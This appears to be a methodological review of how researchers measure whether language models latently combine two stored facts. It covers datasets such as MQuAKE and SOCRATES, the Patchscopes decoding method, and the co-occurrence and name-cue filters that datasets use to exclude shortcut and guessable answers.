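$K$, the set of questions for which a model has both facts, differs from model to model, so two models' composition rates usually come from different questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) sorted two models' answers to MQuAKE, a collection of questions with up to four hops. For GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, $K$ contained 531 two-hop questions, and the model answered 233 of them correctly (44%). For Llama 3 8B, $K$ contained 1,029 two-hop questions, and the model answered 609 correctly (59%).

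At most 531 questions count towards both rates. Even if every question counted for GPT-J is also counted for Llama, Llama could have answered anywhere from 111 (21%) to all 531 of them correctly. The extremes are implausible, but we can't tell from the two rates which model is better at joining the same pair of facts.

The selection could also make a better model look worse. Suppose two models each join the facts in half of the questions about famous people. One also knows the facts behind an equal number of questions about obscure people, and joins them in 20% of those questions. Its composition rate is 35%, compared with 50% for the model that knows less. For the same reason, a model's rate could fall after further training without any loss of ability.

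Yang and colleagues' answer is comparative latent composability, which uses only questions that qualify for every model in the comparison. If $D_m$ is the set of questions in the denominator for model $m$, and $D$ is the set that all the $D_m$ have in common, the score is

$$\text{comparative latent composability of } m = \frac{|R_m \cap D|}{|D|}.$$

The models now answer the same questions, so differences in what they recall no longer affect which questions count, but the set is smaller and less typical. If five models each recall both facts for 60% of the questions, the shared set contains at most 60% of the questions, and about 8% if the models' knowledge is unrelated. Real models learn from similar text, so the overlap should be well above 8%. The weakest model still strongly affects which questions remain, and it probably recalls facts mostly about famous entities. Adding another weak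 model can change every model's score. The comparative figure is therefore useful for ranking a particular group of models, while a model's own latent composability better describes how it handles the facts it recalls.

### Right and wrong answers from the inside

Biran and colleagues compared what happens inside a model when composition succeeds and when it fails. For each of six models, they first removed the guessable questions, which were 10–14% of their 82,020. They then built two subsets:

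- The "correct" subset has questions where the model got the two-hop answer and the first single-hop question right.
- The "incorrect" subset has questions where the model got both single-hop questions right and the two-hop answer wrong.

The second fact was not checked in the "correct" subset, so that subset can include a question where the model names Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" but fails when asked for John Lennon's spouse. Such an answer would not count towards the composition rate. The two subsets may therefore differ in what the model knows as well as in whether it joined the facts.

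The sizes of the subsets also don't give a composition rate, because Biran and colleagues sampled cases to get subsets of similar size. They took up to 100 correct cases and up to 50 incorrect ones for each type of bridge entity. For Llama 2 7B, this gave 388 correct and 351 incorrect cases, so the 53% share of correct cases is not the model's composition rate.

The researchers looked for the bridge entity with Patchscopes, a method for turning a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes for each token at each layer) into text. For example, they ran the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and recorded the hidden state at the end of "Imagine". They then ran it on a list of names, such as Syria and Samsung, that had short descriptions and ended in a placeholder, and replaced the placeholder's hidden state with the recorded one. They tried every combination of layers, with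 three samples for each, and counted the bridge as decoded if the model continued with John Lennon in at least one sample.

They also looked for the correct answer in the hidden state at the end of the question:

| Model | Bridge decoded, correct subset | Bridge decoded, incorrect subset | Correct answer decoded, incorrect subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 33% |
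| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 52% |

These figures don't reliably divide the failures into "bridge not found" and "bridge found but not used". For Llama 2 7B, that division would be 59% and 41%, but the same reasoning would mean that the model failed to find the bridge in 44% of the questions it got right. Some of those answers may have come by a direct route that skips the bridge, and in others Patchscopes probably failed to detect it. Patchscopes misses some entities, since it decoded the correct answer in only 71–86% of the cases where the model went on to give that answer.

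Suppose instead that Llama 2 7B relied on the bridge for every correct answer. Patchscopes detects the bridge in 56% of those answers and in 41% of the failures. If it works equally well on both, the model had found the bridge in 41/56, or 73%, of the failures. The share of failures in which the model didn't find the bridge could therefore be 59% or 27%, depending on whether every missing signal is counted as a missing bridge or some are attributed to Patchscopes failing to detect it. For Llama 3 8B, the same correction would lower this share from 54% to zero.

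Biran and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, but the figures could also be too high. A model with 32 layers gets about 3,000 attempts per question, and a text describing the song "Imagine" might well mention Lennon. Liu and colleagues, who use the same method, warn that output from early layers is noisy and can match an entity by accident.

The last column of the table is a bigger problem for the two-way split. In a third to two thirds of the failures, Biran and colleagues could decode the correct answer, yet the model produced a different one. It had apparently completed both hops and then failed to select the result. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues' models failed questions despite having learned every fact, the correct answer was often present in the model at the end of the question, but it was weak, or no stronger than the bridge.

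A model may also find the bridge too late to use it. Biran and colleagues explain many failures this way, but the timing evidence is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

"Found but not used" is easier to establish in a model built for the purpose. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on artificial facts and located the bridge at layer 5. When they replaced its hidden state with the state for the same entity from a different fact, the model still reached the right answer, so the bridge was well formed. The failure occurred in the layers above. If a fact appeared in training only as a single-hop question, those layers learned only to output an answer that earlier layers had already found, and never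 learned to look the fact up from a bridge. Zhang and colleagues then trained just the upper layers on single facts, presented as hidden states instead of words, and the model got much better at the two-hop questions it had failed. This is good evidence that the failure exists, but it doesn't show how common the failure is in large models trained on ordinary text.

### Failures that aren't failures to join facts

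Some failures are visible in the answer itself. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, wrote 20 two-hop chains and tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on them. The models correctly answered nearly every single-hop question but only 11 to 14 of the 20 two-hop questions. Their typical mistake was to answer with the bridge, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

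This model did the first hop but not the second. It may be unable to do the second hop in this context, or it may have misread the question as asking for the country. Researchers can count such answers separately with almost no extra work, because a two-hop dataset already contains the name of the bridge entity.

Yavuz also asked each two-hop question in two wordings. Gemma 3 1B recalled all 40 facts and answered 11 of the 20 questions correctly in each wording. It answered 9 correctly in both wordings and 13 in at least one. Its composition rate is therefore 45% if both answers must be correct, 55% if each wording is scored separately, and 65% if one correct answer is enough. These figures are rough because there are only 20 chains, and some chains have an obvious shortcut, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to Paris without going through France.

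Inconsistent recall and scoring errors also produce apparent failures. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 failures from their double-gate test and attributed 70 (28%) to scoring or formatting, because the model's reasoning in those cases was largely correct. They put the resulting inflation at 14–21% of errors, which is hard to reconcile with the 28% they counted. They also call their failure rate an upper bound on true composition failure, but that holds only if none of the correct answers are spurious, and many of their questions can be guessed.

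Models also misread questions that they would understand if asked alone. Hosseini and colleagues found that several models solved a maths problem in isolation but got it wrong when a second problem followed it, often by overlooking a word such as "each". In Khandelwal and Pavlick's main tests, the model saw ten example inputs and outputs instead of a question in words. A model could fail because it couldn't work out from "Q: Cape Fear, A: 1942" that it should give the director's year of birth, which has little to do with joining facts.

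### Chain of thought as a control

Letting a model write out its steps helps estimate how many failures come from faulty questions. Of the SOCRATES questions whose facts it knew, GPT-4o composed 92.8% with chain of thought and 7.6% when it had to answer immediately. Bad questions and incomplete answer lists should cause failures in both conditions, so they can account for at most the 7.2% that GPT-4o still got wrong with chain of thought, or about 8% of its failures when answering immediately.

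The 7.6% comes from a 2024 model on an unusually strict dataset. On four of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, the same model had a gap of 49%, so it composed about half of what it knew. Those tasks included arithmetic and naming the capital of the country that contains a given park, and nobody had removed the guessable answers. Newer models also do better without written steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% of the two-hop questions correctly, about half of Gemini 3 Pro's score, though these are raw accuracies.

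Writing out the steps doesn't always remove most of the failures. On Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still had gaps of 18% and 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. Failures that remain after chain of thought are a good place to look for faulty questions. When Yu and colleagues turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, it corrected 23 of 32 failures. Its failure rate on ranking events fell to 4%, but its rate on questions about which event came after another remained at 53%. At least one of these questions, like some of those about intervals, has two right answers, because both the Black Death and the invention of the printing press came after Magna Carta.

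Writing out steps can help a model recall a single fact, so success with written steps doesn't show that the model had the knowledge all along and only failed to combine it, as researchers sometimes conclude. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models with reasoning on and off, on mostly single-hop questions. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one dataset, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy helped less, so the extra computation improved accuracy even though the text had no content.

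The content of the reasoning helped too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned while reasoning, deleted statements that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. A model that answers the "Imagine" question after writing a paragraph about Lennon may have needed the paragraph to recall whom he married.

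A correct answer with written steps doesn't prove that the model had stored both facts. Calderon and colleagues found some facts, though these were uncommon, that models could give only after reasoning. Without reasoning, the models couldn't produce them even when shown the original passage. The storage test may have missed these facts, or the models may have inferred or guessed them from other things they knew.

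A wrong answer with written steps doesn't show that a fact was missing either. Gekhman and colleagues found that when a model invented a fact while reasoning, its final answer was substantially more likely to be wrong. A model that would have recalled Lennon's spouse without written steps could get her wrong after inventing a fact in those steps.

These problems have a limited effect in SOCRATES, where the models had already recalled both facts without reasoning. They would matter more if chain of thought replaced the single-hop check, because a model that can recall a fact only by writing out its reasoning would again be counted as failing at composition. Chain of thought is more useful for finding questions that the model cannot answer even with reasoning.

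## Questions whose first and last entities appear together in training text

Chain of thought can't show whether a model used the bridge entity to reach a correct latent answer. Yang and colleagues illustrate how a model could skip the bridge with a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, so the correct answer is the United States. Johansson is also American, and many documents mention both her and the country. A model could therefore answer correctly by naming the country it associates most strongly with her, without working out the year.

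The subject-object shortcut occurs when the model learns to go directly from $e_1$ to $e_3$, without using $e_2$, from text in which $e_1$ and $e_3$ appear together.

Text that mentions both entities may be unrelated to the question. Few people who mention Johansson and the United States together are thinking of the Olympics, so the association gives the right answer only by luck. It would give the wrong answer for an American actor born in 1980, because that year's Summer Games took place in Moscow. Articles about the song "Imagine", by contrast, often mention Yoko Ono because Lennon was her husband, so the association reflects the two facts that the "Imagine" question is meant to test.

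### Evidence that models answer by association

Researchers first studied this habit with single facts. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) gave sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in ___" to models such as BERT, which learn by filling in blanks. They examined whether the models simply chose the place that appears most often with Obama.

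They counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same sentence of the training text, which was Wikipedia and a collection of books. For each sub, they compared the object that appeared with it most often to the runner-up. They also included prompts for which this most frequent object is a wrong answer, such as "Paris is not the capital of". A model that relies on association instead of attending to the whole sentence will still answer "France".

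When an object was the one that appeared most often with the subject in the training text, this raised BERT-base's chance of predicting it by 18.5 percentage points. The same calculation gave an effect of only 0.2 points for a simulated model that always answered correctly, so correct answers alone don't produce a large effect. The effect varied greatly between relations. Across 25 retrained versions of BERT, it averaged almost nothing for people's occupations and about 58 points for capitals and manufacturers.

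Elazar and colleagues inferred cause and effect from existing counts instead of retraining the models on altered text. Their inference holds only if they accounted for everything that influences both the counts and the predictions, and they say this assumption can't be tested. The models they studied are also small and old, and work differently from the ones in current two-hop studies.

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, extended the idea to chains of facts. They searched Wikipedia for the first and last entities of 3,000 MQuAKE questions with two to four hops. For more than two thirds of the questions, both entities appeared in at least one paragraph together. "Twitter" and "United States of America", from a question about the citizenship of Twitter's CEO, appeared together 35,435 times, while "Jerry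 Rivers" and "Donald Trump", from a question about the head of state of Jerry Rivers's country, never appeared together.

They then used knowledge editing, which changes individual facts stored in a model. Suppose a model has learned that Japan will host the next Olympics, and researchers change the host to France. If the model now names France as the host but still answers "Asia" when asked which continent will host the Games, it may be linking the Olympics directly to the continent without using the host country.

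Ju and colleagues tried three editing methods on GPT-J and Llama 2 7B and asked each edited question in three wordings. Even though the model answered all the single-hop questions correctly, it gave the old answer to at least one wording in 15–24% of cases and to all three in 9–12%. The first and last entities tended to appear together more often in the text when more of the wordings produced the old answer.

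But an old answer can also come from composition. The edit may change the model's answer to a direct question about the host without changing the host it recalls in the middle of a two-hop question. The model would then combine the outdated fact that Japan is the host with the correct fact that Japan is in Asia, and give the old answer.

Ju and colleagues also tried to erase the shortcuts. For pairs that appeared together more than 10 times, they found the neurons (individual units of the network) that contributed most to the two-hop answer and set them to zero. This cut the share of cases with an old answer from 29–32% to 21–25% in Llama 2, and by at most 4 points in GPT-J. Most of the old answers remained, and the erasure might have disrupted a route through Japan just as easily as a direct one. The editing results therefore suggest that these models used shortcuts, but 15–24% is probably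 too high an estimate of how often.

### How SOCRATES excludes these pairs

Yang and colleagues took a more direct approach in November 2024, which was to throw out every question that might allow the shortcut. They built the dataset roughly as follows:

1. Choose pairs of relations for which the first and last entities are unlikely to have a direct connection. A song and its performer's spouse would be a poor choice.
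2. Combine facts with these relations into about 100,000 candidate cases.
3. Collect the aliases of $e_1$ and $e_3$, meaning all the names that each entity goes by, and search about 4.8 billion documents for them. Remove the case if any document contains an alias of both.
4. Down-sample the cases that survive, leaving 7,232.

Separate filters remove cases whose answers a model could guess or infer from a name. The final dataset is about 7% the size of the candidate pool. A larger share of candidates passed the search, but down-sampling discarded some of them.

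The rule in step 3 is very strict, since one document in 4.8 billion is enough to remove a question. It removes the questions about Johansson and "Imagine".

Older datasets have many such questions. Press and colleagues measured the compositionality gap with a dataset called Compositional Celebrities. Yang and colleagues later checked that dataset against Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and found that the first and last entities appeared in the same document for 85.3% of the questions, and for 100% of the questions about capitals. They also evaluated models on a version of their own data that allowed shortcuts, where the composition rate was about three times as high as on the filtered version.

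### From a shared document to a shortcut

It is tempting to conclude that most right answers on the older datasets are spurious. That argument has four premises:

1. $e_1$ and $e_3$ appear together in the text on which the model trained.
2. The model learned an association between them from that text.
3. The association favours $e_3$ over the other plausible answers.
4. The model answered from the association instead of joining the two facts.

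The 85.3% figure supports the first premise and says little about the others.

**Premise 2** depends on how often the entities appear together. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a copy of English Wikipedia in which they had labelled the entities mentioned in each passage. Their 1-billion-parameter models correctly answered up to 7.4% of the questions in a set dominated by obscure facts, but up to 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear in the same passage. The number of shared passages tracked accuracy better than the subject's popularity did. A small model may therefore learn no usable association between two entities that share only a few passages. However, these were single-hop questions, and a passage that mentions both the subject and the answer of such a question will often state the fact itself. For a two-hop question, the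 shared passage may not state either fact; one that mentions Johansson and the United States need not state anything about the 1984 Olympics.

Premise 3 requires a comparison with wrong answers. Johansson must also share documents with France, Japan and most other large countries. Compositional Celebrities is about famous people, and in a collection as large as Dolma, almost any famous person will share a document with almost any capital city. The 100% figure for capitals would be much more informative alongside the same figure for randomly chosen wrong capitals. If that were also close to 100%, a shared document alone would not help a model choose the right capital. A difference in frequency could help, and Elazar and colleagues measured that difference.

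Premise 4 is the hardest to establish, because a model can have learned the association and still join the facts. Elazar and colleagues also trained a model called RoBERTa on the same text as BERT, and its most-frequent-companion effect was 5.8 points, less than a third of BERT's. So models can differ greatly in how much they rely on the association, even when the entities appeared together equally often in their training text.

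Ju and colleagues looked for signs of shortcuts inside GPT-J by comparing the neurons that mattered for a multi-hop question with those that mattered for its single-hop questions. If the model takes a shortcut, the two sets should overlap less. The overlap was 3.4% for first and last entities that appeared together at most 10 times and 2.9% for more frequent pairs. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and the overlap was low even for the rarer pairs, which should have offered no shortcut.

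A better test would use questions for which the association and the facts give different answers. For example, researchers could ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year an actor was born, using American actors born in 1984 and others born in 1980. A model that relies on nationality would answer "United States" for both groups, while a model that combines the facts would answer "Soviet Union" for the second. This test doesn't require searching the training text.

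The SOCRATES filter avoids most of these difficulties because it relies on the absence of co-occurrence rather than its presence. If $e_1$ and $e_3$ never appeared together, the model could not have learned a direct association between them, so a right answer must have some other explanation. This conclusion holds even if premises 2 to 4 are all false for the discarded questions. A right answer on SOCRATES is therefore fairly good evidence of composition, whereas the audit of Compositional Celebrities is only weak evidence of shortcuts.

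The filter still assumes that the search found every case of $e_1$ and $e_3$ appearing together, and that no indirect association leads to the answer. Ju and colleagues point out that a model could reach $e_3$ through an entity other than the intended bridge. It might associate Johansson with Hollywood, and Hollywood with the United States, even if no document mentions Johansson and the United States together. The search in step 3 can't detect such a route, so SOCRATES has to rely on its tests for guessable answers to catch it.

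### Searching text that the model may not have seen

Most companies don't publish their training data, so the 4.8 billion documents are a stand-in for it. Two entities that never appear together in these documents may still appear together in the data a model trained on.

Ju and colleagues counted the same pairs in Wikipedia and in a sample of Dolma with about 10 billion tokens, and the two sets of counts had a correlation of 0.74. One public corpus therefore gives a reasonable idea of which pairs are common in another. But SOCRATES depends on whether a pair appears zero times or once, which this kind of correlation doesn't measure.

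Suppose a pair appears on average once in every 4.8 billion documents. The search has a 37% chance of finding no example, while a separate training set of the same size and kind has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The search will therefore often miss rare pairs that are in the training set, and it will miss more of them if the training set is larger than the stand-in. For a pair that appears ten times on average in the same number of documents, the chance of a miss is only about 1 in 20,000.

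If a model's training text resembles the documents searched, the pairs that the search misses should mostly be ones the model has seen together very few times, which probably isn't enough to create a strong shortcut. Gottesman and colleagues' models were poor at recalling facts whose entities shared fewer than 100 passages, and making the model larger helped little with those facts. However, their largest model has only 1 billion parameters, and current frontier models are far better at recalling obscure facts.

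The risk is also greater when a company trains a model on licensed books, private data or text written by other models, because a search of public web pages wouldn't cover them. A search completed in 2024 also can't cover later text, including web pages that discuss the dataset's own questions. The filter is therefore less reliable for a model trained in 2026 than for the models that Yang and colleagues tested.

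Yang and colleagues added a check with Google Search, which covers much more of the web than their documents do. The search leaves out books and private data, so it can miss pairs that a model saw in training. It also includes pages that appeared after the model's training ended, so it can flag pairs that the model never saw.

Models with public training data avoid the problem. Yang and colleagues used one, OLMo 7B, for a case study because they could consult the full record of its training. The model produced only 13 successes, which is enough to examine how individual answers arose but far too few to estimate a composition rate precisely. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 also may not reach its answers in the same way as a frontier model.

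Balesni and colleagues think filtering at this scale is too difficult to support strong conclusions about how much models memorise. This seems too pessimistic about SOCRATES, where removing just the common pairs is enough to prevent most use of the shortcut. But their objection is fair when someone claims that a particular right answer from a closed model can't have come from memory.

### Matching names instead of entities

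Even with the right text, searching for an entity's name can miss passages about it and match passages about something else. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of Buffalo, New York. A search for its full name misses passages that call it "Buffalo", "the city" or "his hometown". Searching for its aliases as well finds more of these passages, but one alias in Wikidata is "City of Light", which is better known as a nickname for Paris.

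They compared several ways of finding passages about 1,000 entities, using a language model to judge whether each passage mentioned the entity. Their own method relies on Wikipedia's links and on programs that identify which entity a word or pronoun refers to.

| Method | Share of retrieved passages that mention the entity |
|---|---|
| Labelled entities | at least 97% |
| Main name, with matching capitals | 84% |
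| All aliases, ignoring capitals | 27% |

These figures are for retrieving many passages per entity with each method. The string searches do better when they retrieve only a few. The last row is closest to the SOCRATES filter, which also searches for aliases.

Although this filter's precision is only 27%, its false matches do limited harm because they remove safe questions, and 7,232 questions remain. They do make the remaining set less representative, since questions about entities with short or ambiguous names are more likely to be removed.

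Missed mentions are more serious, because they let through questions that allow the shortcut. But the filter looks at whole documents, while Gottesman and colleagues looked at passages. An article that calls Buffalo "the city" in its fifth paragraph has probably given the name in its first, where the filter can find it. The models also seem to learn less from indirect mentions, so the mentions that a string search misses may matter least. Gottesman and colleagues found that, among facts whose entities shared more than 10 passages, the ones their model got right had a somewhat higher share of passages that named both entities explicitly.

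The choice of a whole document matters for another reason. Researchers have used four different definitions of appearing together:

| Work | Unit of text that both entities must share | Text searched |
|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues | sentence | Wikipedia and books |
| Ju and colleagues | paragraph | Wikipedia and a sample of Dolma |
| Gottesman and colleagues | passage used in training | Wikipedia |
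| Yang and colleagues | document | about 4.8 billion documents |

Percentages from these studies are therefore not comparable. Yang and colleagues count two names as appearing together even if they are at opposite ends of a long document. The model may never have processed those names together, because developers cut long documents into shorter sequences for training. Developers also often join unrelated documents to fill a sequence, so two entities can share a training sequence without sharing a document. A document search can't detect these pairings, but they are accidental and rarely repeat, so a model is unlikely to learn much from them.

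Labelling entities in the full training text of a large model would take a lot of computing time. Gottesman and colleagues needed five days on eight high-end processors to label English Wikipedia, which is about 0.09% as large as the training text of OLMo 2, a later open model. At that rate, the same processors would need about 15 years to label the whole training set. Running the string search first and labelling entities only in the documents it flags would be faster. This would restore questions that false matches had removed, but it would not find mentions that the string search missed.

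### Discarding genuine composition

The filter removes every question whose first and last entities share a document, whether a model answers it by association or by joining facts.

The filter discards some of the questions that would best distinguish composition from association. In the earlier example of the American actor born in 1980, the correct answer is the Soviet Union, but the model's strongest association is with the United States, so a correct answer would be good evidence of composition. Yet the filter removes this question if even one document mentions both the actor and the Soviet Union.

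It also removes some kinds of question almost entirely. Hardly any question about a famous song and its performer's spouse would survive, because people who write about the song also write about the marriage. The surviving relations connect entities that have little to do with each other, such as a person and an event from the year of their birth. SOCRATES results vary so much with the type of bridge entity that the choice of relations alone could change the average substantially.

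Karmim and colleagues criticise earlier work, including that of Biran and colleagues, for not controlling whether a model saw the two facts together in training. They argue that a model might then succeed because it memorised the facts jointly instead of composing them. SOCRATES largely meets this criticism, because a document that states both facts normally names the head, the bridge and the answer, and the filter removes every question for which it finds such a document.

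But seeing two facts together may be part of how models learn to compose them. Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine invented facts when both appeared in the same training document. A model might read about "Imagine", Lennon and Ono in one article and store the facts in a form it can combine later. Its answer would then depend on the shared document, but it wouldn't be a shortcut, because the model would still go through Lennon to reach it. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether models could learn composition this way from related facts that naturally appear together in long documents.

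If they can, a composition rate measured on SOCRATES underestimates how often models join facts in general. It would still be a good estimate of how often they join facts they have never seen together. That narrower ability is the relevant one for someone who wants to know whether a model can draw new conclusions from separate pieces of information.

Another way to block the shortcut, without searching for documents, is to join facts that have no natural connection. Greenblatt does this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, for example by asking who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Technetium and the winner may well share a document, but technetium will also share documents with many other chemistry laureates, so the association gives the model little help in choosing between them. This method targets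 premise 3 rather than premise 1. However, the questions are unnatural and come from a small number of templates.

### Explaining the threefold difference

The comparison between the filtered and unfiltered data is the most striking evidence that shortcuts matter. But there are two reasons to doubt that two thirds of the right answers are spurious, even if the composition rate is three times as high when shortcuts are available.

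The filters for shared documents and for guessable answers remove some of the same questions. Suppose that together they disqualify 20 of a model's 30 right answers. Of these, 12 fail both the document search and the guessing test, 4 fail only the search, and 4 fail only the guessing test. Whichever filter is applied first will remove 16 answers, and the other will remove 4. The total is the same either way, but the number attributed to shared documents depends on the order, so there is no single correct figure for their effect.

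The second is that the two versions contain different questions. Famous entities are more likely to share a document, and models may also find it easier to join facts about them. In an invented example, a model never uses shortcuts and joins facts in 30% of questions about famous entities and 10% of questions about obscure ones. If 90% of the unfiltered questions are about famous entities, its composition rate is 28%. If the filter removes all of those questions, the rate falls to 10%, even though none of the model's original successes were spurious.

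The real filter is less extreme, and the evidence from Elazar and colleagues suggests that models probably use associations at least some of the time. Shortcuts probably cause some of the drop, but the comparison can't show how much. To find out, researchers could sort the questions by whether the entities share a document and whether the model can guess the answer, then compare composition rates across the four groups. They would need to compare questions within each pair of relations and among entities of similar popularity. Any remaining difference between guess-resistant questions with and without a shared document would be a much better estimate of the shortcut's effect, although it would still include any genuine help that models get from seeing the two facts together.

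## Answers that can be guessed from the wording or from a name

A model can sometimes guess the answer to a two-hop question even if no document mentions both the head entity and the answer. The wording may suggest a common answer, or the head entity's name may reveal the bridge entity. Searching training text doesn't reliably remove such questions, so researchers also compare facts in Wikidata or ask models to guess.

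### When the relation suggests the answer

In text, "the country of" is often followed by "United States", so a model may give that answer whoever the question is about. This is a relation-object shortcut, in which the model has learned to connect the wording of a relation with an object that often follows it.

Such guesses can raise a score considerably. Suppose the answer to 30 of 100 questions is "United States", and a model combines the facts correctly on half of the questions and answers "United States" on the rest. It answers 50 questions correctly by composition and another 15 by guessing, so it scores 65%.

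Ablated questions can expose these guesses. There are three obvious ways to cut down the "Imagine" question:

| Removed | What is left | What a right answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The head entity | "The spouse of the performer is" | The model has a favourite answer to questions of this form |
| The first relation | "The spouse of Imagine is" | The model links "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono |
| The whole description of the bridge | "The spouse is" | The second relation alone is enough |

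Biran and colleagues removed the head entity in one prompt and the first relation in another. For SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues also removed the head entity in one prompt, but in the other they left out the whole description. Since neither of their prompts mentions the head entity, the prompts can detect only relation-object shortcuts, and Yang and colleagues rely on a document search to deal with direct associations between the head and the answer. They write that Biran and colleagues overlook those associations. This seems unfair, because the prompt without the first relation, "The spouse of Imagine is", was meant to detect them, although one odd sentence is a much weaker safeguard than a search of billions of documents.

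For Biran and colleagues, this filter left most of the 82,020 questions:

| Model | Questions left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70,625 | 13.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70,972 | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71,569 | 12.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70,334 | 14.2% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 73,058 | 10.9% |
| Pythia 12B | 74,056 | 9.7% |

These totals combine the two prompts, so they don't show how many questions each shortcut affected.

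The exact wording of an ablated prompt strongly affects whether it shows that a model can guess the answer. Yang and colleagues give two examples from Qwen 2 72B. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Turid Balke was born, which was 1921, and the answer is Albert Einstein. Qwen named Einstein in reply to the full question and also when the prompt began only "In the year", but it named Arthur Ashkin when the prompt mentioned "the birth year of the person". The pattern was reversed for a question about who won the golf Masters in the year Mario Cuenca Sandoval was born, 1975. Qwen named Tiger Woods when the prompt said "in the year", but it gave the correct answer, Jack Nicklaus, when the prompt said "the person's birth year".

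Qwen answered the full question about Cuenca Sandoval with "Jack Nicklaus", then added that the year was 1966. Nicklaus won the Masters that year too, so the wrong bridge gives the right answer, though a year stated after the answer may not reflect how the model reached it. Nicklaus won six times between 1963 and 1986, so a model with only a rough idea of someone's age could do well by naming him. Ablated prompts are poor at detecting this kind of guess because removing the name also removes any hint of the person's age.

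Questions with the person's name removed can also fail to test for guessing because they make little sense. When Qwen had to name the city that hosted Eurovision in "the person's year of birth", it began what looks like a news story about the most popular place to be born in the UK. That reply doesn't show which city the model would have guessed in the full question.

Replacing the head entity with an invented one may work better than deleting it. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) did this for single facts in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*. A model can't have memorised where an invented person was born, so a consistent answer must come from the wording or the name. They counted an answer as consistent if it was among the model's three most likely answers for at least five paraphrases. A two-hop version could ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year "Adam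 Doe" was born. The question stays grammatical, but researchers would need several invented names because each has its own associations.

Filtering with ablated prompts can also remove genuine compositions. A song has no spouse, so a model might reasonably interpret "The spouse of Imagine is" as referring to the spouse of the song's performer. If it then reaches Ono by recalling that Lennon performed the song and was married to her, it has combined two facts, but the filter treats the answer as a shortcut.

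Dropping questions whose answer matches the model's guess also removes some that match only by coincidence. In the invented example, the guess matches the answer to all 30 questions about the United States, including the 15 that the model answered by composition. Dropping all 30 leaves no questions with the most common answer.

Dataset builders can avoid some of this by choosing questions that are hard to guess. Yang and colleagues left out relations with few possible answers, such as a person's blood type. For their tests on real-world facts, Zhang and colleagues capped each answer at 20% of the questions for a pair of relations, and dropped pairs with fewer than 10 different answers. A model that always gives the most common answer can still score up to 20%. The advantage of the cap is that it doesn't depend on how a model responds to a strange prompt, and every model gets the same questions.

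### When a name reveals the bridge

A model can infer that the University of Washington is in the United States because Washington is a place there. If the question asks for the national anthem of the university's country, the model only has to recall "The Star-Spangled Banner".

Filters for such names go back to *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019), which examined BERT's answers to LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about single facts. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it answered Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. It also gave wrong answers for three other French-speaking actors, with Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane.

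They removed revealing names from LAMA in two steps:

1. Delete the question if the subject's name contains the answer, as with "Apple Watch" and "Apple". This removed 12% of all questions, and 81% of those about manufacturers.
2. For questions about a person's language, nationality, or place of birth or death, ask BERT which language, country or city the first name is common in, and do the same for the surname. Delete the question if the right answer is among BERT's top three for either name. This removed 56% of the questions about nationality and 58% of those about native language.

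The smaller BERT model's average score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first step and to 20.2% after the second. This drop probably reflects the loss of helpful names rather than the loss of questions that were easier for other reasons. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT in which a numerical representation of the entity, learned from Wikipedia, replaced its name. This version had no access to the spelling, and its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%.

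Name cues also weaken the single-hop check, since a model that infers someone's birth country from their name can pass without having stored the fact. Saynova and colleagues applied similar filters to 1,209 single facts that researchers often use to study recall and that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They judged that the model's answers for 510 of these facts (42%) probably relied on superficial cues in the name or the wording. A cue can be present without the model using it, so the true share may be lower.

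SOCRATES has a version of the name filter for two kinds of first hop, the country a university is in and the country a person was born in. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to list likely countries from the name alone. For universities, they told the models to look for place names and non-English words. For people, they asked about the first name and the surname separately. They dropped the case if either model listed the right country. A simpler rule drops any case where one of the three entities' names contains another. This rule would remove the earlier question about the president of Somalia if the answer is Somalia.

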